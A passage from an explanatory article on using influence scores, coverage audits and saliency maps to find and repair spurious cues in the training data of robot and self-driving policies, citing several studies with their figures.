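$$\mathrm{score}(\xi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{R(\tau_j)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau_j}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi} I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)$$

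Here *I* is the influence of a demonstrated step (*s*,*a*) on the log-probability of an action *a′* that the robot took, as estimated with TRAK. A demonstration scores badly if it made the actions in failed attempts more likely. The researchers used 25 attempts for each real task.

One of these tasks closely resembles the cone example. A robot arm had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it sideways if it stood alone and upwards if another book lay on top. The arm learned from 120 demonstrations:

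| Background | Book on top? | Correct pull | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | No | Sideways | 60 |
| White | Yes | Upwards | 20 |
| Dark | Yes | Upwards | 40 |

Both pulls were equally common overall, but three-quarters of the scenes with a white background called for a sideways pull. In tests against a white background, the robot often pulled sideways even when there was a book on top, and it succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts (44%). After Agia and colleagues removed the worst-scoring half of the training demonstrations and retrained the robot, it succeeded in 21 of 25 (84%), a difference too large to attribute to chance.

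An alternative method trains a classifier to separate the states in failed attempts from those in successful ones. It seemed to attribute the failures to the book on top, and failures did happen when that book was there. But the demonstrations with a book on top are the ones that teach the robot to pull upwards, so removing them would strengthen the bad behavior.

*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a task where a robot returns a box. In the largest group of demonstrations, the tablecloth was dark, there were irrelevant objects on the table and the robot dragged the box. In a second group, the cloth was light, there were no irrelevant objects and the robot had to lift the box to avoid an obstacle. Only the smallest group combined irrelevant objects with an obstacle, and the groups were in a ratio of about 3:2:1. The trained robot sometimes dragged the box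 into the obstacle. Selecting demonstrations by influence increased the smallest group's share and raised the success rate from 52% to 74%.

These rankings seem to reflect the data as well as the policy that produced them. Agia and colleagues found that data chosen with a small policy also improved a much larger robot model pretrained on many tasks.

In *DataMIL*, Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025) avoid real trials, which are slow and can be dangerous, by measuring a policy's performance as its loss on a few held-out demonstrations of the target task. In one version of their method, they train policies on many random subsets of the data and fit a linear model that predicts performance from which samples were present. A sample's score is its coefficient in that model. On 50 simulated tasks, where the available data mixed expert demonstrations with poor exploration, selecting the top 10%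 of samples improved performance by 10% over the best rival selection methods.

On one of these tasks, selecting data by held-out loss instead of real success rates produced only slightly worse data. This supports using held-out loss to select data, but gives less support for using it to find bias. If the held-out demonstrations link background and action in the same way as the training data, a policy that relies on the background will predict them well, just as the Pong policy that copied its previous action did well on held-out data.

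### Finding a cue that nobody suspected

Agia and colleagues knew about the white background because they had designed the task around it. Their method improved the dataset without anyone having to name the cue, but they didn't test whether it could reveal the cue to someone unaware of it. They leave interpreting influential demonstrations to future work.

Dass and colleagues found that their highest- and lowest-ranked samples typically looked similar, often with the same robot or from the same dataset. Similar scenes can come with different actions, so one sample may help while another that looks almost the same may harm. A person looking through the images for a pattern could easily miss the difference.

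In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted misleading signals in partly artificial datasets and confirmed that the trained models relied on them. They then tested whether three kinds of explanation, including rankings of training samples, could help a user who didn't know what the signal was to detect it. All three were ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare explanation methods on this task and concludes that some may work.

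### Other ways to look for bias

An investigator who can change the environment can test a suspicion without influence scores. In CoinRun, moving the coin was enough to expose the problem, while the levels missing from the training data would have had no scores. Agia and colleagues did something similar with a robot that had to tuck a box under a shelf. Of the 120 demonstrations, 80 showed the box being slid and 40 showed it being picked up first. When the researchers changed how the weight was distributed inside the box, a change the robot couldn't see, the trained robot slid the box and failed every time.

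Attribution became useful at that point because there were failures to trace. The scores identified the demonstrations behind the weakness that the altered environment had revealed, and curating the data by influence brought the success rate to between 84% and 88%. But somebody had to think of changing the weight, and some changes are too dangerous to try on a real road.

A *coverage audit* compares the dataset with a list of situations the agent should handle. The University of York's guidance on the safety of autonomous systems, in *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*, calls for assurance that the training data sufficiently cover all operating scenarios. In the cone example, the audit counts four combinations: 98 records with both cone and worker, two with a cone alone, none with a worker alone and none with neither. Having no records of a worker without a cone is an obvious danger that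 the influence scores couldn't show. After the first update, the car would brake for such a worker only 62% of the time.

Audits get harder as the list of features to check grows. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, though checking the features two at a time leaves only 180 to count. An audit also can't find a gap in a feature nobody listed. Even when there are enough records, they may still be inaccurate, or the policy may have learned the wrong rule from them.

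Saliency maps need neither the training data nor a list. If the investigator hides the cone from the updated car when a worker is also present, the probability of braking falls from 73% to 62%, so the car clearly uses the cone. Real maps are harder to interpret. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use them for reinforcement learning agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They tested such claims on Atari games and recommend using the maps to explore ideas rather than to explain behaviour. Adebayo and colleagues add that methods of this type can indicate that a model relies on a misleading signal when it doesn't.

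### Repairing the data

Even when retraining has confirmed which records caused an action, deleting them can be a bad repair, as the cone example shows. The table gives the probability of braking after one update, with the same learning rate and starting point as before.

| Change to the 100 records | Lone cone | Cone and worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 73% |
| Delete all 98 records with a worker | 38% | 38% |
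| Delete 96 of those 98 | 50% | 56% |
| Give the two lone-cone records 49 times the weight | 50% | 56% |
| Collect 96 more lone-cone records | 50% | 56% |

Deleting every record that encouraged braking at a lone cone also removes everything the car had learned about workers. The last three repairs balance the data, and further updates would lower the probability of braking at a lone cone below 50% while raising it for workers.

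These fixes have the same effect here only because the records are perfect. Deleting 96 records leaves only four to learn from. Reweighting relies entirely on the two exceptions. If one of them had an advantage with the wrong sign, the two would cancel out, and the car would still lean towards braking at lone cones, with a 56% probability. Among 98 separately collected records, one such error would hardly matter.

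Correcting the rewards wouldn't help this car, since its rewards are already right, but it could help the car that cuts in. Subtracting 2.02 from the reward for each simulated merge would lower the value of merging from 1 to −1.02. However, a developer has to know the real collision rate to choose that number, and the simulated drivers would still give way every time, so anything else the car learned from their behaviour would remain wrong.

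Experiments with real agents confirm that deleting training data can hurt performance, as Irfan and colleagues found when they left out their car's bad experiences. Xu and colleagues trained one policy on 720 demonstrations of six real tasks, and it succeeded in 60% of 150 trials. Removing a third of the demonstrations at random lowered the success rate to 50%, and removing the third that ranked lowest by an expert's standard of quality lowered it to 47.3%. Using influence to choose which demonstrations to remove raised it to 68%, but that is only twelve more successes than with the full data and could be partly luck.

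Selecting data by influence score can also introduce bias. When Xu and colleagues ranked the demonstrations for all six tasks in one list, the selection kept 115 of the 120 for picking fruit but only 13 of the 120 for stacking bowls. Scores from different tasks weren't comparable in size, so they had to combine each demonstration's rank within its own task with its rank for the other tasks.

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, had the same problem within a single task. When they selected individual steps by influence, they got too many moments of grasping and lost much of the reaching that comes before. So they average the scores over each trajectory and keep or drop it whole. This preserves more variety, but they can't keep the good part of a poor demonstration.

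Datasets vary widely in how much data a developer can remove without making the policy worse. In three simulated tasks, Agia and colleagues found that about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for lifting an object, while removing almost any demonstration made the robot worse at a moderately harder task. In the hardest task, which needed two arms, removing more than two-thirds of the data improved the policy. The attribution scores don't show how much data to remove, so a developer has to try several amounts and retrain the policy each time.

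Of these repairs, only collecting the missing cases can fill an empty cell in a coverage audit. It may take few records, as with the randomly placed coins in 2% of CoinRun levels, or many, as with the mouse that kept returning to the corner where the cheese used to be. Once new data exist, attribution can help choose which of them to add. Agia and colleagues also used their scores this way, and for the box with the shifted weight it worked about as well as filtering the old demonstrations. But they needed existing recordings of people picking up the box to choose from.
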